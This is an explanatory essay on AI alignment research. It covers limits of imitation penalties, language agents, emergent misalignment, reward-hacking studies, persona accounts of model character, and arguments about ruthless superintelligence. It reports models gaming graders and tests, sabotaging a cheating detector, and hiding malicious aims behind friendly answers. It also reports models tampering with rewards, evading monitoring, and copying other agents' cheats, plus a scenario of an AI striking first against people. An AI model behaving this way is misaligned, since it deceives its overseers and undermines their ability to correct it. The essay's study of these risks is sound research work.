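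An RL agent can switch to behaviour that fits the second hypothesis, even though the imitator gives that hypothesis a probability of only a millionth. Always doing something to which the imitator gives probability p makes the agent diverge from the imitator by −log p, in units called nats, so the switch would add about 14 nats, only once. After that, the agent behaves as the second hypothesis predicts, so it can maximise reward for the rest of its existence with almost no further divergence.

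Informally, the theorem is that after any event that is simple to describe and has never happened before, some policy earns close to the maximum reward while staying close to the ideal imitator. How close it stays to the imitator depends on a constant and the length of the programs needed to describe the event, the reward and one further number. It does not depend on how well the people in the data behaved. More data helps only by leaving fewer simple events that have never happened, and Cohen and colleagues prove that their number shrinks extraordinarily slowly. They compare this to self-driving cars, which still meet unprecedented road conditions after enormous amounts of driving.

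If near-maximum reward requires taking control of the reward, as Cohen argued in 2022, this policy would be catastrophic. But the theorem shows only that such a policy exists within the limit, and training might never find it. The ideal imitator is also impossible to build. My figure of 20 bits is far too low for a real case, since the extra program has to include a method for searching through plans, which might take thousands of bits. A strict limit on an agent's total departure from the imitator over its lifetime could therefore rule out such a policy, but a limit per token might not, because small departures add up. If an agent writes a million tokens and departs from the imitator by an average of 0.01 nats per token, its total departure is 10,000 nats.

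### The teacher who stopped talking

Cohen and colleagues also looked for this effect in a real language model. They used the base version of Mixtral, an open model trained only to predict text, and had it continue a conversation between a teacher and a student. They trained a copy with reinforcement learning to write the teacher's lines, while the original wrote the student's. After each student reply, the teacher received a reward between 0 and 1, based on another program's rating of how positive the reply was. Each conversation ended after 256 tokens.

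The researchers first tried the usual fixed penalty but found it hard to tune. Either the agent found a strategy so rewarding that the penalty no longer mattered, or the penalty stopped it from learning anything. They therefore gave the agent a strict budget of either 10 or 20 nats per conversation. Ten nats lets it settle on behaviour that the original model would produce about once in 22,000 conversations.

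With 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and its empty reply counted as neutral, which earned the teacher 0.5. Silence takes up very few tokens, so the teacher could collect this reward many times before the conversation ended. It also switched from double to single line spacing to fit in more turns. Most of the divergence from the original model came when the teacher first fell silent. After that, the original model also predicted silence, so continuing added little divergence. With 10 nats, the teacher tried the same thing with moderate success.

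GPT-3.5 Turbo compared pairs of transcripts and chose the original model's teacher over the 20-nat teacher 88.7% of the time and over the 10-nat teacher 84.7% of the time. In longer conversations with the same total budget, the share of empty replies stayed about the same for the 10-nat teacher and rose for the 20-nat teacher.

Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations in the training data has a teacher who keeps saying nothing when a student says things like "I didn't want to bother you." If they are right, the 10-nat teacher stayed within 10 nats of the imitator but moved more than 10 nats away from the people the imitator was copying.

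A silent teacher is not dangerous, and the researchers chose a reward that nobody would want to maximise. They trained only seven agents and discarded one because it had not learned to earn much reward. The theorem needs the most rewarding behaviour to be simple. Silence happened to be simple, but the researchers acknowledge that their experiment doesn't test whether the most rewarding behaviour usually is. They did find that an agent can use a small budget to push a language model into a simple pattern that people rarely follow, and then stay there. This step makes the penalty unreliable, and it happened with a weak model and a tighter constraint than developers normally use.

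### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues want to keep the penalty but change the imitator, using a design from *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022). They show that another common measure of distance would be worse, because an agent limited by it would shift probability only towards the actions that earn the most reward, even if the imitator were perfect.

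This imitator keeps a set of plausible hypotheses about the person and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns to it. Suppose one hypothesis is that a manager facing a contract will sign it 60% of the time and reread it 40% of the time. Another is that she will sign it 50% of the time, reread it 40% of the time and forge a signature 10% of the time. The imitator will sign 50% of the time, reread 40% of the time and never forge a signature. The other 10% of the time, it will stop and ask a person what to do.

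As long as the imitator's set of hypotheses includes the true one, it is never more likely than the real person to take a given action. If the person would never do something, the imitator's probability of doing it is zero, whatever the reward. Cohen and colleagues describe the change as replacing "Don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "Don't do anything I mightn't do". The imitator would ask for help less often as it learned.

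Nobody yet knows how to build a practical version. Several models trained separately could stand in for the set of hypotheses, but Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to endorse this where a mistake could be catastrophic, because the models might all miss the same possibility. The design would also rule out some useful behaviour because no person would have thought of it. Somebody would have to be available whenever the system stopped to ask, so companies that sell agents to work unattended for hours would have to give up some of that autonomy.

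## An agent built around a language model

Cohen's cautious imitator changes the model itself, but the philosophers Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2023) look for safety in the program around it. Their paper, *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe*, discusses the language agent, a program that uses a language model to plan and act, with tools and a memory. They argue that language agents are much easier to align than agents trained by reinforcement learning, and that their arrival should reduce the risk of losing control of AGI by a factor of about ten.

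### Goals in a text file

A language model on its own answers a prompt and keeps no record of it. In a language agent, a program built around the model stores sentences in ordinary files, and these serve as the agent's beliefs, goals, plans and observations. The program has the model summarise what has just happened, saves the summary, and asks the model for a plan that fits the stored goals and beliefs.

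The main example is Smallville, a simulated town that Joon Sung Park and colleagues built in 2023 with GPT-3.5. Each resident began with a written backstory that gave an occupation, relationships and goals. The program logged everything a resident observed. The log soon became too long to use whole, so the model scored each memory for importance and picked out the relevant ones. It also drew general conclusions from the resident's memories and wrote a daily plan, which it could revise as things happened. One resident, Sam Moore, woke up with the goal of running in a local election and spent the day asking for votes, and by evening the whole town was discussing his chances.

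Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini say such an agent behaves as though it had beliefs and desires, so people can predict it much as they predict each other. Their argument does not require the beliefs and desires to be real.

### What plain language is supposed to fix

An agent trained by reinforcement learning is guided only by a numerical reward, which it can earn without doing the intended task. One such agent learned to flip a Lego block instead of stacking it. A language agent can be told to "Put the red Legos on top of the blue Legos", and GPT-4 could already distinguish flipping a block from stacking it. For the same reason, a language agent told to win a boat race would not circle a lagoon collecting points.

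Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think that stating an agent's goals in plain language also addresses goal misgeneralisation. An agent that knows keys are only for opening chests will stop collecting them when it has enough. In another of Koch and Langosco's experiments, an agent learned to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze. When it then had to choose between a red diagonal line and a yellow gem, it tended to choose the gem. Its training had not established whether colour or shape mattered, but designers could tell a language agent which one they meant.

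The third problem is that nobody can read a neural network's reasons from its internal numbers. In a language agent, the goals and plans are written in English. The model that writes them is still opaque, but we can understand a colleague's plans without understanding their neurons. A program could also check each plan before the agent acts on it, for example by having GPT-4 grade the plan for danger or by requiring ten copies of the model to agree on it.

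They concede that an agent might still go wrong in an unfamiliar situation. In their example, an agent mining the seabed, out of contact with people, discovers an intelligent form of life that the mining harms, and it might keep digging. They reply that a person might do the same, and that the agent would at least leave a readable explanation.

### From 10% to 1.9%

To put numbers on this, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini take the last four of Carlsmith's six premises, which gives the risk of catastrophe if somebody builds AGI:

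0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.10

In the more modest of their two examples, language agents halve the probabilities of the premises about alignment and disempowerment, and reduce the one between them, that some systems will seek power, by a quarter. The last premise stays the same:

0.20 × 0.49 × 0.20 × 0.95 ≈ 0.019

In one example, the risk falls from about 10% to 1.9%, roughly a fivefold reduction. The other example divides the probabilities of the alignment and disempowerment premises by ten and halves the probability of the premise between them. This lowers the risk to 0.05%, a reduction of about 200 times. The paper's rough summary is a tenfold reduction, which neither example produces.

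The alignment and disempowerment premises have the most effect on both results. In the modest example, halving both accounts for a factor of four, and the remaining change adds only a third more. The lower figure for disempowerment assumes that people, or weaker AI systems, will read an agent's files and disable it if it plans to seize power. If they can't rely on what they read, that premise goes back to 0.40 and the total rises to 3.7%.

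Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini chose these reductions to illustrate what "very substantial" and "moderate" might mean, and nobody measured them. The revised figures also include a judgment that companies will use language agents widely, because these agents plan well, take instructions in ordinary language and are easier to understand than rival systems.

### What companies did to the model inside

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini consider the possibility that a future model, which they call GPT-10, develops goals of its own. If asked to plan a Valentine's Day party, it might write a plan that secretly serves those goals. They reply that nobody tells the model its answers control an agent. They add that its internal numbers do not change while the agent runs, and that anything it saved for later would be stored in a file that people can read.

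They also posted the paper on the Effective Altruism Forum, where a commenter disputed this. Developers already trained models on whole conversations, and the commenter expected them to train some models specifically to act as agents. Such training would in effect teach a model what its outputs were for. Kirk-Giannini answered that this would be "something quite different from a language agent", and that less safe designs were not an objection to the one he and Goldstein had proposed. The commenter replied that the other designs would matter a great deal if they worked better or made more money.

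The commenter predicted the agents of 2025 and 2026 more accurately. These agents still look like language agents, with a model, some tools, instructions in plain text and notes that the model writes for itself. But developers now train the model by reinforcement learning on long tasks, with rewards from tests and graders. These rewards bring back the proxies that plain language was supposed to replace. An instruction in a file controls an agent only if the model is disposed to follow it, and that disposition comes from training. OpenAI's o3 became more inclined to please its grader as training went on, and other models have learned to cheat on tasks they understood.

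Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini foresaw the pressure to use reinforcement learning. They expected language agents to struggle with tasks that need practical know-how or experimentation, and warned that this would attract money to it. They suggested confining reinforcement learning to separate modules for narrow skills, such as operating a particular tool, but companies applied it to the part of the agent that plans.

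It has also become less certain that people can learn an agent's reasons by reading what it writes. A 2023 study by Miles Turpin and colleagues found that when a hint in the prompt led GPT-3.5 or Claude 1.0 to an answer, the model sometimes gave other reasons for the answer and didn't mention the hint. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini tried similar prompts on GPT-4 and did not see the problem, so they were not very worried. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that its new flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, was better aligned than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but harder to monitor.

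Plain instructions still specify a task better than the height of a block does. But the 1.9% figure is for an agent whose planner learned from text and has no information that it is running an agent, so it is a poor guide to the systems companies now sell.

### Knowing what people want and wanting it

One of the oldest fears about AI is that a machine will follow an order literally and do great damage in the process. In Yudkowsky's *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007), someone's mother is trapped in a burning building, and they wish for her to be further from its centre. A genie could grant this by throwing her out of the building. In a 2017 talk, Soares used the scene from *Fantasia* in which Mickey Mouse tells a broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room. He called it "pretty realistic" as fictional depictions of AI go.

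Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, pointed out that GPT-4 generally does what he means, and said he did not expect near-future models to fail badly at filling a cauldron. He accepts that MIRI's writers never thought a superintelligence would be ignorant of human values, and he does not claim that GPT-4 cares about them. His claim is about a narrower problem they called value identification, which is to produce a usable function that separates good outcomes from bad ones. A machine that merely knew the difference might lie about it or stay silent, but anyone can ask GPT-4 whether an outcome is good and get an answer nearly as sensible as an average person's. Barnett argues that MIRI had expected this problem to be hard as well, so its writers should now think alignment is somewhat easier than they did.

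Yudkowsky replied in the comments on Barnett's essay that getting something into an AI's preferences is different from getting it into its predictions. Another defender of MIRI argued that programmers could always have told a machine to phone a stranger and ask what is good, and nobody thinks that would solve alignment. A critic answered that the stranger would be slow and would not know the situation, whereas a language model can be part of the system that makes the decision. In *Won’t AIs care at least a little about humans?*, in the online supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares say they don't expect an AI to adopt an idea as a preference just because its training text mentions it.

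The distinction is real, but nobody could test it if no behaviour could ever show that a model wants something, and one commenter asked MIRI's defenders what evidence they were relying on. Another commenter, Vojta Kovarik, gave the most useful version of their position. He thinks current models do care about people's preferences, and that the hard part is getting powerful models to do so robustly. By this he means that they don't also care about other things, such as accurate prediction, that their concern for people doesn't turn into a concern for approval in new situations, and that it survives much heavier optimisation. He said he would change his mind if there were a language model that nobody could trick into breaking its rules, even without extra filters on its inputs and outputs.

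Barnett seems right that the literal-minded genie is a poor picture of a modern assistant. But his evidence comes from models responding to instructions, and a reward in training still works literally. Requests also leave a lot unsaid, which people fill in from shared culture and experience, and an agent may not have enough of either. *Why AI Needs a “Genie Coefficient”* (2026), published on security expert Bruce Schneier's blog, warns with invented examples that an agent asked for coffee might buy a coffee plantation, or order a cup for delivery in three weeks.

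### Human-like agents as rivals

In its May 2025 essay on paperclip maximisers, AI Frontiers argues that language models' imitation of people weakened the classic case for danger. On its reading, that case treats an AI's final goal as a random draw from all possible goals, few of which leave room for people. Training on human text makes the goal far from random. The classic case also led people to expect that AIs would maximise more single-mindedly as they got better at reasoning. In one version of Bostrom's story, an AI that has to make exactly a million paperclips can never be certain of its count, so it turns the solar system into equipment for counting them. Language models became good at reasoning without behaving like this, which the essay attributes to their imitation of people.

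Training a model on tasks with checkable answers could undo this effect. The change in o3 is some evidence that it does, although the goal of satisfying a grader is still very different from a random goal.

Peter Salib, who co-wrote the essay, argued in 2024 that a rational AI might not want to build a more powerful successor because it could not be sure the successor would share its goals. That reluctance would slow self-improvement only if the AI could influence whether the successor was built.

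The AI Frontiers essay's main addition is that human-like AI could still be dangerous because it would compete with people for resources. People rob each other and go to war over scarce resources. According to the essay, how AI systems and people behave would depend on what each side thinks the other will do.

Suppose peaceful trade is worth 10 to an AI, striking first is worth 6, and being struck first is worth nothing. If it thinks people will attack with probability p, staying peaceful is worth 10 × (1 − p), so it should strike first once p exceeds 40%. It would strike out of fear of being attacked, even though peace would have been better for both sides. If trade were worth 15, the threshold would be 60%.

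The essay proposes to make peace more attractive by giving sufficiently capable AI systems the right to make contracts, own property and bring some kinds of lawsuit. This could work between parties of similar strength. It offers much less protection against a system that could take everything with little loss to itself, because that system would gain more by striking first than by trading. Property rights would also let AI systems grow rich lawfully, and people might lose control of the economy without a fight.

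### Aligned with whom?

An agent that does what it is told can still be told to do harm. If its goal is a sentence in a file, the agent's owner can easily replace it with a worse one. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini exclude deliberate misuse from their estimate, so the 10% and the 1.9% refer only to loss of control.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, argue that efforts to reduce one danger can increase the other. An AGI that did not share its operators' goals might disempower humanity. One that shared them completely would give the operators the same power, which they could use to seize control secretly or to persuade whole populations to accept them as rulers. They would struggle to carry out either plan with an AGI that didn't reliably follow it.

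This would not have to happen if the AGI were aligned with everyone whose interests matter morally. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung therefore call the problem a trade-off rather than a strict dilemma. They think current methods make it worse in practice, because the training that teaches a model to be helpful and harmless can also teach it to serve a dictator. A little further training can also remove a model's safeguards. The inventors of constitutional AI, a method in which a language model supplies the feedback for training, acknowledged that it could make "pernicious systems" easier to train.

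An AGI determined to resist misuse might be very good at it. But safety researchers also want systems that let people correct them, and a system that accepts correction from its developers may also accept it from whoever has bribed, coerced or replaced them. Fixing its goals permanently would make it harder to hijack, but those goals could then come to differ from what people want. Partial alignment might combine both dangers, because someone could have enough control to use the system for one catastrophic act while no one had enough to stop it from taking over.

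Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung admit that this is speculative and that they looked at only a few alignment methods. They don't recommend leaving AGI misaligned. They favour more emphasis on measures that should reduce both risks, such as slowing the race between companies and countries, having outsiders assess systems before release, and making developers liable for harm. Publishing a powerful model's weights (its internal numbers) is a harder case because it lets anyone retrain the model for a harmful purpose, but also helps independent safety researchers and keeps the most capable systems from belonging to only a few companies.

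## Language models trained on tasks where they could cheat

The tests and graders that developers use to train language agents can have faults, as the scoring in OpenAI's boat race did. The boat agent only learned a trick that worked in one lagoon, but in 2025 researchers found that a language model can generalize much more broadly from bad behaviour in one narrow task.

### Six thousand insecure programs

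Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues reported the first such result in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They further trained GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that already behaved well, on 6,000 coding tasks. In every example, a user asked for code and the assistant supplied a program with a security hole without mentioning it. The examples contained nothing about ethics or AI.

The new model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time, as it was trained to do. It also gave alarming answers to questions unrelated to code. It said machines should enslave people, praised Nazi ideology, and told a bored user to look in the medicine cabinet for expired drugs. MeteoWeb's *La scienza dimostra come l’intelligenza artificiale può diventare malvagia* (2026) reports misaligned answers about 20% of the time for GPT-4o and up to 50% for GPT-4.1, a more capable model. The usual test for this effect is a set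 of eight open-ended questions, such as how to make money quickly, so these rates don't show how often these models would misbehave in ordinary use.

Betley and colleagues called the effect emergent misalignment, meaning that training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it misbehave much more widely. They ran two controls. GPT-4o stayed well behaved when they trained it on secure code, so training on code was not enough to cause the effect. In the second control, they kept the insecure programs but had the user ask for insecure code for an educational purpose, such as a cybersecurity class. That model also gave normal answers in their tests. The main difference from the original training data was that the assistant was no longer deceiving the user.

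The effect doesn't require code. The researchers trained other models on number sequences generated by an AI instructed to be evil, and these models sometimes gave similar answers, mainly when a question was formatted like the training data.

### Cheating on Claude's own training tasks

Reward hacking can happen in normal training without anybody intending it, so it is a more realistic danger than training an assistant on thousands of sabotaged programs, which no company would do deliberately. Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied reward hacking in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025), together with researchers from Redwood Research, an AI safety and security nonprofit, as CyberScoop reported.

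The researchers started with a pretrained model and taught it that there are ways to pass coding tests without solving the problem. Some versions learned this from invented documents, and others from a description in their instructions. They then ran reinforcement learning on coding tasks from Claude's real training, choosing ones where this kind of cheating worked. When the model learned to cheat, every measure of misalignment rose sharply, according to IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'*, although nobody had trained the model to do any of the things being measured.

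In one test, the researchers asked the model to help write a program to detect cheating in coding tasks, as Anthropic's own staff might. It tried to sabotage the program 12% of the time. When they asked it a simple question, such as what its goals were, about half of its responses contained private reasoning about how to hide a malicious aim behind a friendly answer. It also cooperated with people who had harmful plans.

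The 12% is the more worrying figure, because a broken detector would make it harder to notice cheating in the next model. Still, the researchers told the model about the cheats beforehand and chose tasks where the cheats worked. Their experiment shows what can happen once a model cheats a great deal, but not how often ordinary training leads to that much cheating.

### What safety training left behind

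MacDiarmid and colleagues gave the model standard safety training, which uses human preferences and chat-style requests. Afterwards it behaved well in chat but remained misaligned when it worked as an agent. Safety training on more varied situations was more effective, and so was preventing the model from cheating.

Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, showed how such a split can arise. They trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient, while the rest were for other dishes and safe. The model gave no misaligned answers to the usual test questions. When they changed "I feel bored on a road trip" to "I feel bored on a fishing trip", 8.7% of its answers were misaligned.

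They found a stronger effect with insecure code. Models trained on 90% insecure code and 10% ordinary helpful conversation looked almost normal, with misaligned answer rates below 0.4% for GPT-4o and 2.1% for GPT-4.1. But when the researchers asked for answers in a code-like format, the rates rose to 25.0% and 43.3%. Training a model on 10,000 examples of good conversation after the insecure code did not fully remove the problem. The model could pass the standard tests and still misbehave when a question contained cues from the bad data.

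As in CoinRun, testers find the fault only if they guess which feature of training to vary. These experiments were small and artificial, but they make it likely that the 2025 result about chat and agents is part of a general pattern. A clean score on standard questions is therefore weak evidence that safety training has worked.

### Telling the model that it may cheat

MacDiarmid and colleagues also tried a remedy called inoculation prompting, in which they told the model in its instructions during training that cheating was acceptable. The model still cheated in more than 99% of cases, but its misalignment on the other tests fell by 75% to 90%. The remedy works like the control in which a user asked for insecure code for a class, because in both cases the assistant has permission for what it does.

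Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, reproduced the main result on an open model, Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters. They gave it 103 coding problems whose tests were wrong, so that honest work would fail and cheating would pass. Misalignment rose as the model learned to cheat, and did not rise in runs where it never learned to. The misalignment tests included one where the model could blackmail someone to stop a new monitoring system, and another where it could frame a colleague for breaking the law. When told that "Reward hacking is considered aligned behavior in this case", the model cheated but scored about as well on the misalignment tests as models that had never cheated.

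Other replications have had less clear results. On some open models, researchers have produced plenty of cheating but only inconsistent misalignment, and Jose and Stastny mention one group that found no measurable benefit from giving permission. Dubiński and colleagues also found that the permission can become a cue, so that a model trained with it misbehaves when it later sees an instruction of a similar form, even one that means the opposite. This happened less, but still happened, when the model trained on its own outputs or on examples with written reasoning, which is closer to how companies use the method.

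Jose and Stastny also tested whether a model could learn the permission in advance, as a general belief. They trained Llama on about 56,000 invented documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find faults. One retold the story of OpenAI's circling boat as the start of a successful approach to building trustworthy AI. The training seemed to instill the belief, since the model defended the idea in debates and approved of its own cheating. But after it learned to cheat, it became more misaligned than models that hadn't been trained on such documents. Its scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across training runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for the others, on a scale where higher is worse.

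Similar documents worked when they linked cheating to something new. A model trained on documents saying that reward hackers prefer to judge ethical questions by consequences gave more consequence-based answers after it learned to cheat. Jose and Stastny therefore suspect that pretraining had already linked cheating with bad character, and that they used too few documents to break the link. They tested only one model, and a larger or better-targeted set of documents might break it. Even so, the model's stated beliefs about cheating were a poor predictor of how learning to cheat would affect it.

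### Choosing a character

A security hole in a program has no logical connection with praise for Nazis. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) explain how the two are related through the people who write such things. All three work at Anthropic and credit many earlier writers with the underlying idea.

A persona is a human-like character that a language model has learned to simulate by training on text. Predicting text well requires some idea of who is writing, so a model acquires a huge number of personas in pretraining. Understanding AI's *The many masks LLMs wear* reports, for example, that a pretrained version of Llama 3.1 identified the journalist Timothy B. Lee from 143 words of an article it could not have seen. Post-training then selects and refines one character, the Assistant, which is the one users mostly deal with.

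The character a language model plays is not completely stable. In February 2024, users of Microsoft's Copilot told it that its name was SupremacyAGI and that the law required them to worship it. Copilot began demanding obedience and threatening people with torture, like a tyrannical computer in a film.

According to Marks and colleagues, each training example is evidence about the Assistant's character. We can write a simple version of this as

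P(c | x, y) ∝ P(c) × P(y | x, c)

where c is a possible character, x is the request and y is the response. The model starts with some probability that the Assistant is character c, multiplies it by how likely such a character would be to give that response, and rescales the results.

Suppose there are only two candidate personas, a saboteur with a starting probability of 1 in 1,000 and a well-meaning assistant. Suppose also that when nobody asks for insecure code, the saboteur writes it half the time and the assistant writes it by mistake 1% of the time. One insecure program then raises the saboteur's probability to about 5%, a second to 71% and a third to 99%. But if a teacher asks for an insecure example, both would supply it, so the probability stays at 1 in 1,000. On the persona account, this is why the same code can corrupt a model in one experiment but not in another. Permission to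 cheat works the same way, because a character who cheats with permission need not be dishonest.

Researchers have also found signs of this inside a model. Miles Wang and colleagues at OpenAI identified a pattern of activity in GPT-4o that became stronger with emergent misalignment, and they could increase or reduce the bad behaviour by adjusting that pattern. The same pattern appeared when the model processed quotations from morally questionable characters in its pretraining text. Marks and colleagues started Claude Opus 4's private reasoning with a statement that it must not reveal its secret goal, and the model went on to write that the goal was making paperclips. Nothing in its post-training would have rewarded that goal, but it is common in stories about dangerous AI.

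Other experiments support the idea that pretraining text shapes the Assistant. Adding more passages about well-behaved AI to a model's pretraining data made the resulting assistant behave better, and adding more about badly behaved AI made it behave worse. In another experiment, a model trained to use 19th-century names for birds began to express 19th-century opinions too.

But the formula is too simple. After 6,000 insecure programs, it would make the saboteur almost certain, yet GPT-4o gave misaligned answers only about a fifth of the time. This may be partly because many other characters fit the evidence, including one who is careless only about code. Marks and colleagues themselves think it is too strong to say that further training merely updates such probabilities. The experiments with fish recipes also suggest that a model can learn several characters and switch between them, which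 makes it harder to speak of a single Assistant.

The persona account is so flexible that it could explain almost any result after the fact, which is the complaint critics made about Yudkowsky and Soares's book. But people have tested some of the account's implications, such as the effect of adding stories about well-behaved AI. It would be even more useful if developers could use it to predict which character a new set of training tasks would select.

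### Is anything behind the character?

Marks and colleagues don't claim that the Assistant character explains everything a model does. They leave open whether anything besides the character acts as an agent, by which they mean something that has preferences about the future and chooses actions to satisfy them.

On one extreme view, the language model itself is an alien agent that plays the Assistant character for its own reasons and could one day stop. This view is usually illustrated with a shoggoth, a shapeless monster from H. P. Lovecraft's horror stories, wearing a friendly mask. On the opposite view, the model runs the character much as an operating system runs a program, without wanting anything itself.

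Marks and colleagues also describe a possibility between these two. A model trained to keep users talking might learn a simple habit of switching characters until one of them holds the user's attention. The system would then pursue engagement even if none of its characters cared about it. Similarly, a model trained to deny knowing about a recent event might answer questions about it as a character who really hasn't heard of it. The system could then deceive users even though the character wasn't lying.

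One of their experiments shows that post-training also affects what the model writes in the user's turn. In a message they wrote, a user says a coin toss will decide whether to give Claude Sonnet 4.5 a probability puzzle or ask it to help poison a city's water supply. The message stopped just before the result, and the model continued it. It wrote the result that led to the puzzle 88% of the time and the other result 1% of the time. Before post-training, the same model usually gave the two results about equal chances in many variations of this test. This could mean that the underlying model has preferences of its own, but it could also mean that the Assistant's traits affect whatever the model writes.

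The answer may depend on how much reinforcement learning developers use. Reinforcement learning can produce goal-directed behaviour that isn't based on human characters, since programs have learned to play chess and Go at a superhuman level without human games to copy. Marks and colleagues give two reasons to think language models are different. Post-training may mostly bring out abilities the model already has, and reusing an existing character is an easier way to do well in training than building an agent from scratch. They expect the first reason to weaken as post-training grows. The second might fail for jobs that no human character has done, such as running hundreds of factories directly from sensor readings.

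Reinforcement learning expanded a great deal in 2025, and their impression, which they didn't check by measurement, is that the persona account predicted models' behaviour as well at the end of the year as before. OpenAI and Apollo Research's results with o3 show why it would be hard to tell from behaviour alone whether the account still holds. A model that increasingly tries to satisfy its grader might be simulating an ambitious student who will do anything for marks, or it might have acquired a drive that isn't part of any character.

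### Many motives or one

In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei used the idea of personas against the classic argument for danger. He wrote that the argument makes a hidden assumption that an AI will focus obsessively on a single narrow goal and pursue it in a clean, consequentialist way, that is, by searching for actions that bring about a preferred outcome. He said that real models are much more complicated psychologically, because they inherit a wide range of human-like motives from pretraining. He still thinks a model could become dangerous, for example by taking on a power-seeking persona or imitating the rebellious machines in science fiction.

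Yudkowsky replied that the classic argument never depended on the machine having only one goal. He and others used the example of a machine with the single goal of making paperclips because one goal is easier to explain. A machine that values each paperclip at 2 and each staple at 3 also has a use for all the steel on Earth, and adding a hundred more products would not change that.

He is right that counting goals doesn't settle the question, which depends on whether any of the goals can always absorb more resources and whether anything else in the system restrains it. But his reply deals less well with Amodei's point about how models pursue their goals. Suppose an agent values finishing a task at 10 and honesty at 4, and compares the two. It will lie whenever it has to in order to finish. If it instead rules out lying, raising the value of the task to 10,000 makes no difference. People often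 rule out actions in this way. Thorstad, for example, would not rob a bank however much money it contained.

Some people who share Yudkowsky's view expect such refusals to disappear as systems become more capable, because a very good planner would stop letting habits keep it from getting results. Nobody has shown this to be true of language models in general, but there is some evidence that training can push them in that direction. After heavy reinforcement learning without safety training, OpenAI's o3 usually broke a promise if that let it finish a coding task. Amodei seems right about what pretraining gives a model, but the important dispute is over how much of it survives reinforcement learning.

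### Good news or bad

Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* reports that several people in AI safety, including Yudkowsky, found emergent misalignment encouraging. They had feared that training on particular examples would teach a model to behave well only in similar cases and leave its goals in other cases unchanged. But if a little bad code can make a model bad in general, a modest number of good examples might make it good in general, by drawing on the idea of goodness it learned from human text. The persona account adds that bad behaviour should come from familiar traits such as resentment or ambition, which people know how to recognise and can look for inside a model.

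The same sensitivity also supports an alarming interpretation. A character that changes after a few thousand examples is a fragile safeguard, and developers can't inspect every training task for faults. Ordinary safety training may leave the problem in place in situations the tests don't cover. A model with a human-like character can still engage in sabotage, and a model that sabotages tools for detecting cheating interferes with developers' ability to correct it.

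Anthropic's follow-up study in August 2026 complicates both interpretations. Richard Qi and colleagues trained a version of Claude, which they called Hacker Opus, on 80 sets of tasks they knew it could cheat on. In simulated tests, it carried out unauthorised cyberattacks, tampered with its reward and tried to avoid monitoring. Yet Astral Codex Ten reports that it did no worse than the ordinary model on alignment tests unrelated to hacking or grading. For example, it refused to help with a terrorist plot. The researchers could get it to help with such things only by telling it that it would be graded and putting a grader in plain view.

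This is better news than the 2025 result, because the cheating did not make the model malicious in general. Astral Codex Ten suggests that the model may see cheating in training as serving a good purpose, much like writing insecure code for a class. The pseudonymous writer Nostalgebraist instead proposes that habits that need no planning, such as an annoying writing style, carry over from training to ordinary use, while elaborate schemes appear only where they help with a graded task. He bases this mainly on his own everyday use of two recent models, so it is a hypothesis for others to test.

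People who run agents can take comfort from this only if graded tasks differ clearly from ordinary work. But much ordinary work also has targets and tests, and developers try to make their training tasks resemble it. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments on six leading models, using 20,111 agents. When Vaid told agents that any work passing the visible tests would be accepted, as a manager might easily say, 33% of them cheated in the first round, before seeing anyone else's work.

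Agents cheated much more often after seeing others cheat. When they saw that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94% cheated too, and 34% did so even when an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat. The effect carried over to a new problem where no earlier work was visible, and where the cheating rate was 70% among agents that had previously seen an accepted cheat and 32% among those that had seen an empty record. Vaid changed only what the agents read and did not train them further. If a persona can shift this easily, a well-behaved model may need protection from the other agents it works with as well as from faulty training tasks.

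## A system that learns beyond human data

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes agrees with the optimists that current language models are mostly nice, and he doubts that their niceness hides a scheme. But in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), he predicts that an artificial superintelligence (ASI) would lie, cheat and steal whenever that benefited it, without caring whether anyone lived or died, unless somebody invents new alignment techniques. He holds both views because he thinks language models get their abilities from people, and that no system can become superintelligent that way.

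### Imitation or search

An AI that founded a company and ran it well for years could not have chosen its actions at random. Some method must have picked out the rare actions that work, and Byrnes thinks only two such methods are effective in practice.

One is imitation, which language models learn in pretraining. Like Cohen and Hutter, he thinks a system that imitates people well would not be ruthless, because most people are not.

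The other is consequentialism, the method of reinforcement learning agents and planning programs, which search for actions that bring about a preferred outcome. Byrnes says these systems use any means available unless their programmers go out of their way to prevent it, and he cites DeepMind's collection of agents that gamed their rewards. In his view, these algorithms turn innocuous aims into ruthless ones. For example, "it's bad to lie" becomes "it's bad to get caught lying", and "it's good if the human is happy" becomes maximising the probability that the human is happy, which the system could achieve by drugging the person.

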